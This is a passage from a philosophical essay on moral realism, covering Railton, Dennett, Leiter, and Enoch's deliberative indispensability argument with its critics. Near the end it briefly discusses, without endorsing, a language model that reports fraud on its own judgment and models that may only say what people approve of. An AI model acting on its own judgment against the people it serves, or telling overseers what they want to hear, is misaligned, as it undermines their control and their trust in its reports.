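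These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to interpret. Badly measured beliefs can also make wrongness look useful, as with the earlier questionnaire, so a researcher who found an extra 0.05 bits would have to measure beliefs very well before attributing any of that gain to wrongness.

Even if she did, someone who doesn't believe in moral facts could say that the extra information is about harm. Workers who are wronged tend to be tired, injured or short of money, and tired people work slowly whether or not anyone has wronged them. If we replaced "is wronged" with "is harmed" in the table and kept the numbers, harm would add the same 0.05 bits.

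We could try to separate harm from wrongness. A flood might harm miners by putting them out of work, though nobody is at fault. An employer might wrong his workers by secretly reading their letters, but do them little or no harm because he never uses what he learned. If the miners become restless and the spied-on workers don't, the extra information is about harm. This seems likely, since it is hard to see how the spying could cause discontent until the workers found out, and after that their belief would explain it.

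Railton has a good reply, which is that wrongness and harm need not be rival explanations. He compares moral facts to chemical valence, which describes how atoms combine. When physicists explained valence in terms of the structure of atoms, nobody concluded that valence did not exist. If an arrangement's wrongness consists in how it distributes benefits and harms, then adding information about its wrongness won't improve a predictor that already has information about the distribution, but the arrangement is still wrong. The reply works only if there is a reason to group those distributions together and call the group "wrong", as chemists had reasons to group atoms by valence.

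### Dennett on real patterns

One possible reason is that the grouping saves effort. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) discusses when saving effort is enough to make something real. Its main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbors that are on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and every other cell will be off.

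Five cells in the right arrangement form a shape called a glider, which reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. To find where a glider will be after 400 steps, we could update every cell at each step, which takes 16 million updates on a 200 by 200 grid. Or we could divide 400 by 4 and move the glider 100 cells along the diagonal, which will be right unless it hits something. Dennett counts the glider as a real pattern, even though cells only turn on and off and nothing moves, because it lets us describe what happens far more briefly than cell by cell. He thinks that beliefs are real in the same sense, and that someone who predicted people by following every particle would miss their beliefs.

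By this standard, a moral feature that lets a network with limited capacity leave out a lot of detail probably tracks a real pattern. The celestial sphere that navigators use also tracks a real pattern, although the sphere itself isn't real.

But many patterns can meet this standard. Dennett allows that two descriptions can each capture the same data fairly well, with different errors, and that there may be no further fact about which is right. A network that predicts which workers will resist might be using the pattern of people whose interests count for little, people who are hurt and able to do something about it, or people whom most readers would describe as wronged. Each of these patterns is real if it shortens the description, and the same is true of the pattern of people whom seventeenth-century villagers called witches.

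### Whether moral explanations are the best ones

Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, argues that Harman and Sturgeon drew attention to the wrong question by debating whether moral facts figure in relevant explanations. The realist's argument says that we should accept a property because it figures in the *best* explanation of our experience, and Leiter says that nobody has shown this for moral facts. When he republished the article in 2007, he concluded that there was no reason to think moral facts were part of the best causal explanation of experience. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Sturgeon sometimes seems to argue only for the weaker claim that there are moral explanations to which we reasonably appeal.

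Leiter's demand is fair, because an explanation can be relevant without being the best one. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers for theft and fraud over about two decades, when the fault lay in its accounting software. The public was outraged in 2024, after a television drama about the case. Saying that the injustice caused the outrage is informative, since people would have been much less angry if the managers had been guilty. But the injustice had existed for years while most of the public paid little attention, so to explain the timing we need the broadcast and the beliefs it produced.

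Sturgeon's explanation of the movement against slavery has the same problem. Many historians dispute that slavery was worse in North America than in Latin America, since sugar plantations in Brazil were among the deadliest places in the hemisphere to be enslaved. Britain also had a mass movement against slavery, although most of its members had never seen a plantation. Religious revival, cheap print and the abolitionists' organizing skill explain more about where and when the movement grew. A realist can answer that the cruelty of slavery explains why the abolitionists' pamphlets horrified readers. That is plausible, but the pamphlets described whippings and the separation of families, and these facts together with the readers' attitudes seem to explain the horror fully.

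Moral explanations do better when we want to compare many cases. "Unjust rule breeds unrest" covers apartheid, feudal estates and denial of the vote, which no list of particular laws could do. If such a theory predicted unrest well, and better than a theory about hardship and the ability to organize, it would meet Leiter's demand. Nobody has yet developed one in enough detail to test it.

Leiter also objected that inference to the best explanation assumes what the realist has to prove, because some philosophers of science don't accept that a theory's explanatory success is a reason to believe in the unobservable things it mentions. Sinclair finds this unconvincing because someone can reject moral facts while accepting electrons because of what they explain. For those who doubt electrons too, realists could argue that moral properties have whatever status charge and temperature have.

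### What a naturalist would have won

Boyd thinks that if historians and social scientists did find such a theory, and the property it described influenced what people call wrong, then "wrong" would refer to that property. People used the word "water" for H₂O long before they knew any chemistry, because H₂O was what usually led them to use it. On Boyd's account, moral words likewise refer to whatever natural properties regulate our use of them.

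Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a well-known objection to Boyd's account in the early 1990s. They imagined a planet much like Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" to guide their conduct as we do, but where a different natural property regulates the words. Perhaps our use follows the effects on everyone's welfare, while theirs follows a set of strict duties. If someone there calls a lie wrong and someone here says it isn't, Boyd's account implies that they are talking about different things, as if one used "bank" for a riverside and the other for a place that keeps money. Most people feel that the two really disagree.

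The same problem arises in the less remote case of the planter and the abolitionist. If different properties regulated their uses of "wrong", the two would not be contradicting each other about the slave auction. Boyd could say that one property regulates both uses, and that self-interest distorts the planter's. He would then have to show that the abolitionist's use is the undistorted one, without relying on our agreement with her.

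One can also ask why anyone should care about the property. Railton's Knave can agree that his own attitude is unjust and add, "But what is that to me?" Railton accepts that the Knave may have no reason to change, because he thinks people's reasons depend on their ends. But moral claims still apply to the Knave. Railton compares them to the rules of logic. Someone may have two contradictory beliefs among their trivial memories and no good reason to spend weeks looking for them, but the beliefs still contradict each other.

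Railton thinks this limit doesn't undermine morality. He would like us to change how we live so that moral conduct more often serves the ends people actually have, rather than try to prove that everyone has a reason to be moral.

This would be a real achievement for a realist who wants to say that the auction was wrong even if the whole town approved, because the wrongness would be a fact about what the sale did to the people sold. But someone who thinks, like Mackie, that moral claims imply reasons that bind everyone will say that Railton has found an important fact about societies and merely labeled it moral. Enoch wants normative truths that do bind everyone. He concedes that they aren't indispensable to explaining anything, so he has to show that they're indispensable in some other way.

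## Enoch's argument from deliberation

Suppose the woman whose brother faked his travel receipts has a very accurate model of herself, and it predicts that she will probably keep quiet and that most of her friends would approve. She still has to decide whether to report him, and these predictions don't settle that, because she wants to know what she should do. Enoch argues that anyone who seriously asks what they should do assumes that there is an answer to discover. He thinks this justifies us in believing in such answers even if they explain nothing.

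He first defended the argument in his dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism* (2003), and later gave a fuller version in *Taking Morality Seriously*. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out the book's version in four steps, roughly as follows:

1. If something is instrumentally indispensable to an intrinsically indispensable project, we are justified in believing that it exists.
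2. Deliberation is an intrinsically indispensable project.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are instrumentally indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we are justified in believing in irreducibly normative truths.

A project is intrinsically indispensable if we can't rationally opt out of it. We can rationally give up golf, but Enoch thinks we can't rationally give up deciding what to do. Something is instrumentally indispensable to a project if giving it up would destroy, or at least greatly weaken, our reason for engaging in the project. Enoch distinguishes this from things that merely make the project possible. Scientists need sleep, for example, but sleep isn't part of what makes science worth doing.

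Enoch models his account of deliberation on explanation. If we stopped believing that the things in our best explanations are likely to exist, we would lose our reason to look for explanations. Giving up electrons in particular wouldn't have this effect, since physicists could replace them with something better and carry on. Similarly, the woman doesn't need any particular normative truth in order to deliberate. She may be mistaken about whether to report her brother, as long as the question has a correct answer.

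Kelley points out in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification* that Enoch's argument from deliberation supports only the claim that there are some irreducibly normative truths. These might all be about prudence, so Enoch needs a further argument for moral truths, which he gives in the next chapter of his book.

In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, Enoch relied on the claim that we can't stop deliberating. McPherson and Plunkett (2014), in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, explain why the version in his book is better. Someone might design creatures that can't stop pursuing a worthless project, and it is hard to see why being unable to stop would justify them in believing anything.

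But "we can't rationally opt out" is itself a normative claim, so Enoch seems to assume some of what he wants to prove. Swaine-Jameson (2022), in *Robust Metanormative Realism*, accepts that this begs the question against people who deny normative facts. He suggests reading the claim as only about the rules of rationality, much as we can say that a move breaks the rules of chess without saying that anyone ought to follow them. This avoids the circularity, but an opponent can ask why breaking such a rule should bear on what exists.

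### Whether deliberation needs robust truths

Enoch supports step 3 by describing what deliberation is like. We just pick when we take one of many identical cereal packets from a shelf, but when we choose between a career in law and one in philosophy, we try to make the right choice. The decision is up to us, but it doesn't seem to be up to us which decision makes the most sense.

Enoch argues that our desires are not enough to tell us which decision makes the most sense, because when we deliberate, we know that they are "merely our desires". The woman wants to protect her brother, but she can still ask whether she should act on that desire.

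Enoch recognizes that his definition of deliberation could undermine the argument. If he defines it as a search for irreducibly normative truths, it obviously needs them, but we may be able to opt out of it. If he defines it as any way of working out what to do, we can't opt out, but it may not need such truths.

In *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, Lenman (2014) argues that Enoch doesn't escape this danger. He describes planning a long drive on Christmas Day, when only petrol stations will be open. He dislikes their food, and he has bread and some chicken that needs using up, so he should make sandwiches. This reasoning can go well or badly, but it doesn't seem to involve any truths beyond the reach of science.

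He then imagines people who deliberate by standards set by their deepest concerns, including love, justice and peace, and who don't care whether there are normative truths of Enoch's kind. He calls this "schmeliberation". It differs from picking a cereal packet because those who do it badly may end up miserable or in a job they hate. He contends that it feels exactly like deliberation. If so, we can't tell from how deliberation feels whether it needs more than schmeliberation does.

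Enoch could reply that these concerns, as a whole, are still arbitrary, since they are only what evolution and upbringing happened to give us. Lenman accepts that they are contingent but thinks they provide all the standards we need. He also denies that people who rely on them have to think about themselves. The woman's concerns are about her brother and the colleagues who might get the blame, so she will think about them.

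The two views differ about a planter who is deciding whether to sell a family. Suppose his concerns fit together well and leave out the people he enslaves. Lenman can condemn the sale, because his own concerns include those people. Unlike Enoch, though, he can't say that the planter's deliberation fails by a standard that holds whatever anyone cares about. This is an advantage for Enoch if there is such a standard, but it doesn't show that the planter needed to believe in one to make up his mind.

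Lenman also argues that if Enoch gave up robust realism, he would probably go on deliberating, because he would still care about his family, his book and justice. This seems right, and it counts against the dissertation's claim that nobody can deliberate sincerely without believing in irreducibly normative truths. Enoch could say that such a person still believes in them without realizing it, just as someone who claims not to believe in induction still expects bread to nourish him. But then it isn't clear what would count as deliberating without the belief.

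Naturalists have a different objection to step 3. Faraci (2012), reviewing the book in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, points out that a naturalist could accept that deliberation needs normative truths and deny only that they are irreducible. Enoch mainly responds that normative facts are too different from natural facts to be identical to them. A naturalist who doesn't share this intuition can use most of Enoch's argument to support naturalism.

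Swaine-Jameson therefore separates the argument that there are normative facts from the argument that they are irreducible. For the second, he supposes that all and only right acts have some natural property, and asks whether they are right because they have the property or have the property because they are right. He argues that naturalists can't defend either answer. But someone who thinks rightness is that property, as water is H₂O, may deny that either explains the other.

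### Why a need might justify a belief

Step 1 is the most surprising, since needing something to exist doesn't usually mean that it does. Enoch defends it by asking why we trust our most basic ways of forming beliefs. We trust DNA tests of paternity because we have evidence that they work. But we get such evidence through perception, memory and inference, and we can't check these without using at least some of them. So there must be some methods we may use without first showing that they work. Enoch calls these basic and asks why they include perception but not reading tea leaves.

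He answers with a general claim he developed with the philosopher Joshua Schechter. If we can't rationally opt out of a project and can't succeed in it without a certain method, we are justified in using that method as basic, though we may later find reasons to stop.

If the best explanations don't tend to be true, inference to the best explanation will mislead us, but no other method will help us explain things either. If they do tend to be true, inference to the best explanation gives us a chance. So it is the only method that could work, and we can't rationally give up explaining things. Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way in the 1930s.

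In the debate with Harman, someone who refuses to believe in anything that isn't part of the best explanation of what we observe is relying on inference to the best explanation. If this method is justified because a project we can't give up requires it, then deliberation, another such project, might justify beliefs too. Enoch challenges his opponents to find a relevant difference between the two projects.

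### What deliberators actually do

Worsnip accepts the general claim for the sake of argument but denies that it supports step 1, because the general claim is about methods and step 1 is about things. We can connect the two in the case of explanation. Inference to the best explanation takes us from the premise that our best explanations include electrons to the conclusion that there are electrons, and using this method is part of what it is to explain things.

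The corresponding method for deliberation would have us conclude that there are normative truths because deliberation presupposes them. Worsnip calls it "inference to a presupposition of deliberation". When the woman decides about her brother, she thinks about how the company will treat him, whether someone else will get the blame, and what she owes each of them. She doesn't use this method. Philosophers use it when they argue about realism, but we can rationally opt out of that debate.

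| | Explanation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| What the project is said to need | Whatever our best explanations quantify over | Irreducibly normative truths |
| Method that leads from this need to belief | Inference to the best explanation | Inference to a presupposition of deliberation |
| Is the method part of the project? | Yes | No |

Worsnip considers the reply that the relevant method is normative reasoning, which deliberators do use. He answers that normative reasoning takes us from facts such as the brother's fraud to conclusions such as "I should report him", but not to any conclusion about what kind of truth that is. He allows that Enoch's general claim might justify ordinary conclusions like this one, which would be an interesting result. But many anti-realists already think these conclusions are justified.

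Kelley replies that Worsnip sets the standard too high. On her reading, a method is indispensable to deliberation if giving up the beliefs it produces would take away much of our reason to deliberate, even if we could still deliberate. The woman then only has to have the presuppositions of deliberation, without having to argue from them. This answers Worsnip's point about what deliberators do. But Enoch's general claim was plausible because it was about methods we could not succeed without. If we could succeed without a method, something else has to explain why we are justified in using it.

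### Hallie, Sparky and Marjorie

McPherson and Plunkett object to the general claim itself. They imagine that Hallie has taken a drug that lets her believe whatever she chooses. A tone-deaf demon sings to her and threatens to torture every sentient being unless she believes that he sounds exactly like Ray Charles. Morally, she ought to form the belief, but it would be irrational as a belief about his singing because she has no evidence for it.

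They conclude that any account of why a method justifies beliefs has to include some positive connection between the method and the truth. Enoch's account includes only a project's need for the method. He would have to say that we shouldn't trust tea leaves because they aren't needed for any project we can't give up. A better explanation is that tea leaves have nothing to do with our futures.

Hallie's belief isn't a direct counterexample to Enoch's account, because he could compare it to the scientists' sleep. Her belief makes it possible to save everyone, but our reason for saving them doesn't depend on how well the demon sings. McPherson and Plunkett therefore add cases that fit Enoch's account more closely.

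In one objection to Enoch's argument, Sparky is an artificial intelligence with the same memory, senses and reasoning as an ordinary person called Sally. Throughout Sally's life, Sparky receives the same sensory evidence as she does and reaches the same ethical conclusions for the same reasons. Sparky may do some things that count as actions, but it can't deliberate about what to do. Enoch's account implies that Sally has a justification that Sparky lacks for believing in normative truths. This seems odd, since they have almost exactly the same evidence.

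In another case, Marjorie has strong evidence that scientists are preventing her decisions from having any effect. If this were true, she would have little reason to deliberate. So Enoch's account seems to give her some justification for believing that her decisions do have effects, regardless of her evidence. But whether they do is an ordinary causal question, and her need to deliberate seems irrelevant to it.

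One reply is that deliberation is connected to truth after all, because in deliberating we are trying to find out what we ought to do, and evolution may have made us reasonably good at this. Enoch argues elsewhere that evolution shaped our normative beliefs to promote survival, and that survival is good, so these beliefs are likely to be roughly right. Lenman answers that "survival is good" is itself one of the beliefs in question, and that we would find it hard to deny even if it were false. McPherson and Plunkett answer that, even if deliberation is reliable, its reliability isn't what justifies belief on Enoch's account.

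Another published objection concerns free will. Perhaps we can't deliberate without assuming that nothing has already determined our choice, but something may have determined it anyway. By contrast, if electrons are part of the actual explanation of something, then electrons exist. So after finding out what deliberation presupposes, we still have to find out whether those things exist, which is again a question about explanation.

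Enoch can reply that he promises only a justification, which further evidence may defeat. Our best explanations can also be wrong. Nineteenth-century astronomers were reasonable to look for Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain Mercury's path, but the actual explanation did not include it. We can reach an actual explanation only by looking for the best one. In the same way, if deliberation really discovers what we ought to do, there must be something that we ought to do.

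This reply is only partly fair. Astronomers could look for Vulcan and fail to find it, but nobody has described an observation that would count against irreducibly normative truths. The free-will example is also disputed, because many philosophers think we can deliberate about a choice that is already determined, as long as we don't know what we will choose.

### A version based on inquiry

Kelley accepts McPherson and Plunkett's demand for a connection with truth and tries to meet it. She replaces projects we can't rationally opt out of with projects that are part of being a successful inquirer. She calls these zetetically indispensable, after a Greek word for seeking.

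Her example is finding out whether a farmers' market sells lion's mane mushrooms, which involves deciding whether to drive or walk and how to get around an accident on the road. We often inquire without making such decisions, but inquiry that includes them is common and important for creatures like us, and would probably fail without them. So if deliberation requires a belief in irreducibly normative truths, successful inquiry requires it too.

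Kelley argues that besides knowing the quickest way to the market, which is an ordinary fact, you must also conclude that taking it makes the most sense. Lenman would presumably say the same about his sandwiches without thinking that this requires robust realism. Kelley leaves open whether it does. She also leaves open whether deliberators believe in normative truths or only accept them for practical purposes, as a lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent.

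Her version does connect the belief to truth, since the belief helps us to find out other truths. She acknowledges that not every such connection is good enough, and requires that it give us some reason to think the method is reliable. She then argues that it does:

1. If a method that successful inquiry depends on were unreliable, we would usually notice. We would then stop relying on it, and few of us would be successful inquirers.
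2. Many of us are successful inquirers.
3. So such methods are usually reliable.

This is convincing for memory and perception, since someone with a bad memory will go to the market on the wrong day and find it closed. But if there were no irreducibly normative truths, you would still drive to the market and find the mushrooms or not, and nothing would show you that your belief in such truths was false. Kelley allows for exceptions where we have no way of knowing that a method is unreliable, and the belief in irreducibly normative truths looks like one of them.

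### How the comparison with mathematics turns out

Baker (2016), in *Non-Optional Projects*, thinks Enoch's kind of argument does better in ethics than in mathematics if we give up holism, the view that evidence supports whole theories. Without holism, we have to ask which projects need mathematics, and some scientific projects may not. It is more plausible that deciding what to do always requires normative truths.

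This gives Enoch an advantage over Quine, but only if step 3 holds. If Lenman is right, no deliberation needs irreducibly normative truths, and the advantage disappears.

Mary Leng's chapter raised the worry that Enoch's argument has normative premises, which arguments for numbers don't need. Faraci (2018), in *Explanation in Ethics and Mathematics*, a review of the collection, thinks Enoch's response succeeds. In that response, *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics* (2016), Enoch says that his argument doesn't need holism as a premise and that "easy-road" nominalism about numbers has several possible counterparts in ethics.

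Leng (2020), in *Should the Mathematical Fictionalist be a Moral Fictionalist Too?*, explains the term "easy road". Field took the hard road by rewriting physics without numbers. Nominalists on the easy road keep using mathematics but believe only what it implies about the physical world. The corresponding view in ethics is that we can talk and think as if there were normative truths without believing in them.

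Leng thinks that anyone who recommends this has to say what such talk is for, and why it would work if it weren't true. She answers that mathematical talk helps us describe and predict physical things. Moral talk is harder to account for. If its purpose is, for example, to settle conflicts when people have to act together, she asks why we shouldn't toss a coin instead.

A deliberator might proceed as if there were a right answer because this makes her consider the alternatives more carefully. That could work even without a right answer of the kind Enoch defends, as long as some choices would serve her concerns better than others. But if she thought that no choice was better than any other, she would have no reason to be careful. The strategy therefore seems to need at least Lenman's modest standards.

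### Networks that predict deliberators

None of these philosophers applies the argument to networks that predict people, so applying it to them is an inference from what the philosophers say. Suppose a network is given the woman's diary, where she has written "I'd be happier if I kept quiet, but that isn't the point." Representing that she doesn't think her own happiness settles the question would help the network predict the next sentence. A feature that did this would represent her commitment to there being something she should do.

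If the network needed this feature, we would have evidence that people deliberate in roughly the way Enoch describes. The feature would still stand for an attitude. If *D* is what she writes, *C* is her commitment, and *T* is the claim that there are irreducibly normative truths, then

P(*D* | *C*, *T*) = P(*D* | *C*)

In Railton's theory, injustice could affect a worker who had no beliefs about it. But Enoch doesn't think normative truths cause anything, so his view gives us no reason to expect *T* to improve a prediction. Faraci also notes that most supposed ethical explanations concern people's behavior or mental states, which people's ethical judgments may be enough to explain.

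A network might distinguish someone choosing a career from someone picking a cereal packet, but this would not help to decide between Enoch and Lenman about step 3, because both philosophers expect that difference. To help, it would have to distinguish people who believe in irreducibly normative truths from people who rely only on their deepest concerns. If Lenman is right, these two groups reason in much the same way and usually make the same decisions, so a network would have little to learn from, except when they discuss philosophy.

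### Systems that choose actions

Enoch's argument is addressed to those who deliberate, and a system that makes decisions, rather than only predicting, doesn't necessarily deliberate. For example, a program that plans delivery routes compares thousands of them and selects the cheapest. Someone else decided that cost was what mattered, and the program never considers whether it should. McPherson and Plunkett's Sparky is the closest published case, and they allow that it might act without being able to deliberate.

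It is harder to tell whether a language model that manages a company's accounts deliberates. It might find the brother's receipts, write a paragraph about honesty and loyalty, and then report him. The paragraph might be deliberation, or it might only imitate how people write when they deliberate. The models in the experiment on reporting crimes nearly always said they would do what they judged right, but both a sincere deliberator and a system that had learned to give answers people approve of would say this.

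We could test whether the paragraph affects the decision by changing the reasons in it. If the model still reported him, the paragraph wasn't how it decided. If the decision changed, the model would at least be using reasons. To deliberate in Enoch's sense, it would also have to treat the goals it acquired in training as merely its own and ask whether it should act on them. It might write that question down without taking it seriously, and nobody has an agreed test for telling whether it does.

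Step 2 would also have to hold for the system. For Enoch, the question is whether the system itself could rationally stop deliberating, which depends on whether it has reasons of its own. Its owners might sensibly replace its reasoning with a list of fixed rules, but that wouldn't settle the question. The example of the creatures with the worthless project shows that building the system so that it can't stop deliberating wouldn't be enough either.

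Suppose a system did meet all these conditions. Enoch's general claim is about what particular creatures need, given their capacities, so it would justify the system in believing in normative truths in the same way it justifies us. The system's meeting the conditions wouldn't strengthen our own justification, though. If Enoch's argument works, human deliberation is enough to support it, and if it fails for the reasons that Worsnip or McPherson and Plunkett give, adding another deliberator wouldn't answer their objections.

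Suppose engineers gave Sparky the ability to deliberate but showed it nothing new about the world. On Enoch's account, Sparky would then seem to have a new justification for believing in normative truths. McPherson and Plunkett describe the reverse case, in which a demon secretly switches off a man's ability to deliberate, and they find it implausible that this would change what he is justified in believing.

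A defender of Enoch could say that Sparky was justified all along because it knew that people like Sally need normative truths. But then Sally's need would be evidence even for someone who didn't share it. That makes sense only if needing something for deliberation is a sign that it exists, and McPherson and Plunkett deny that anyone has shown this.

An artificial deliberator could be more useful as evidence for step 3. People may treat their choices as having right answers because of how humans evolved or the languages we speak. If a system that had never learned from human writing also came to ask whether its goals were worth pursuing, that would suggest that the assumption comes from deliberation itself, though the assumption could still be false. Today's language models can't provide this evidence, because they learned to write about their choices from us.
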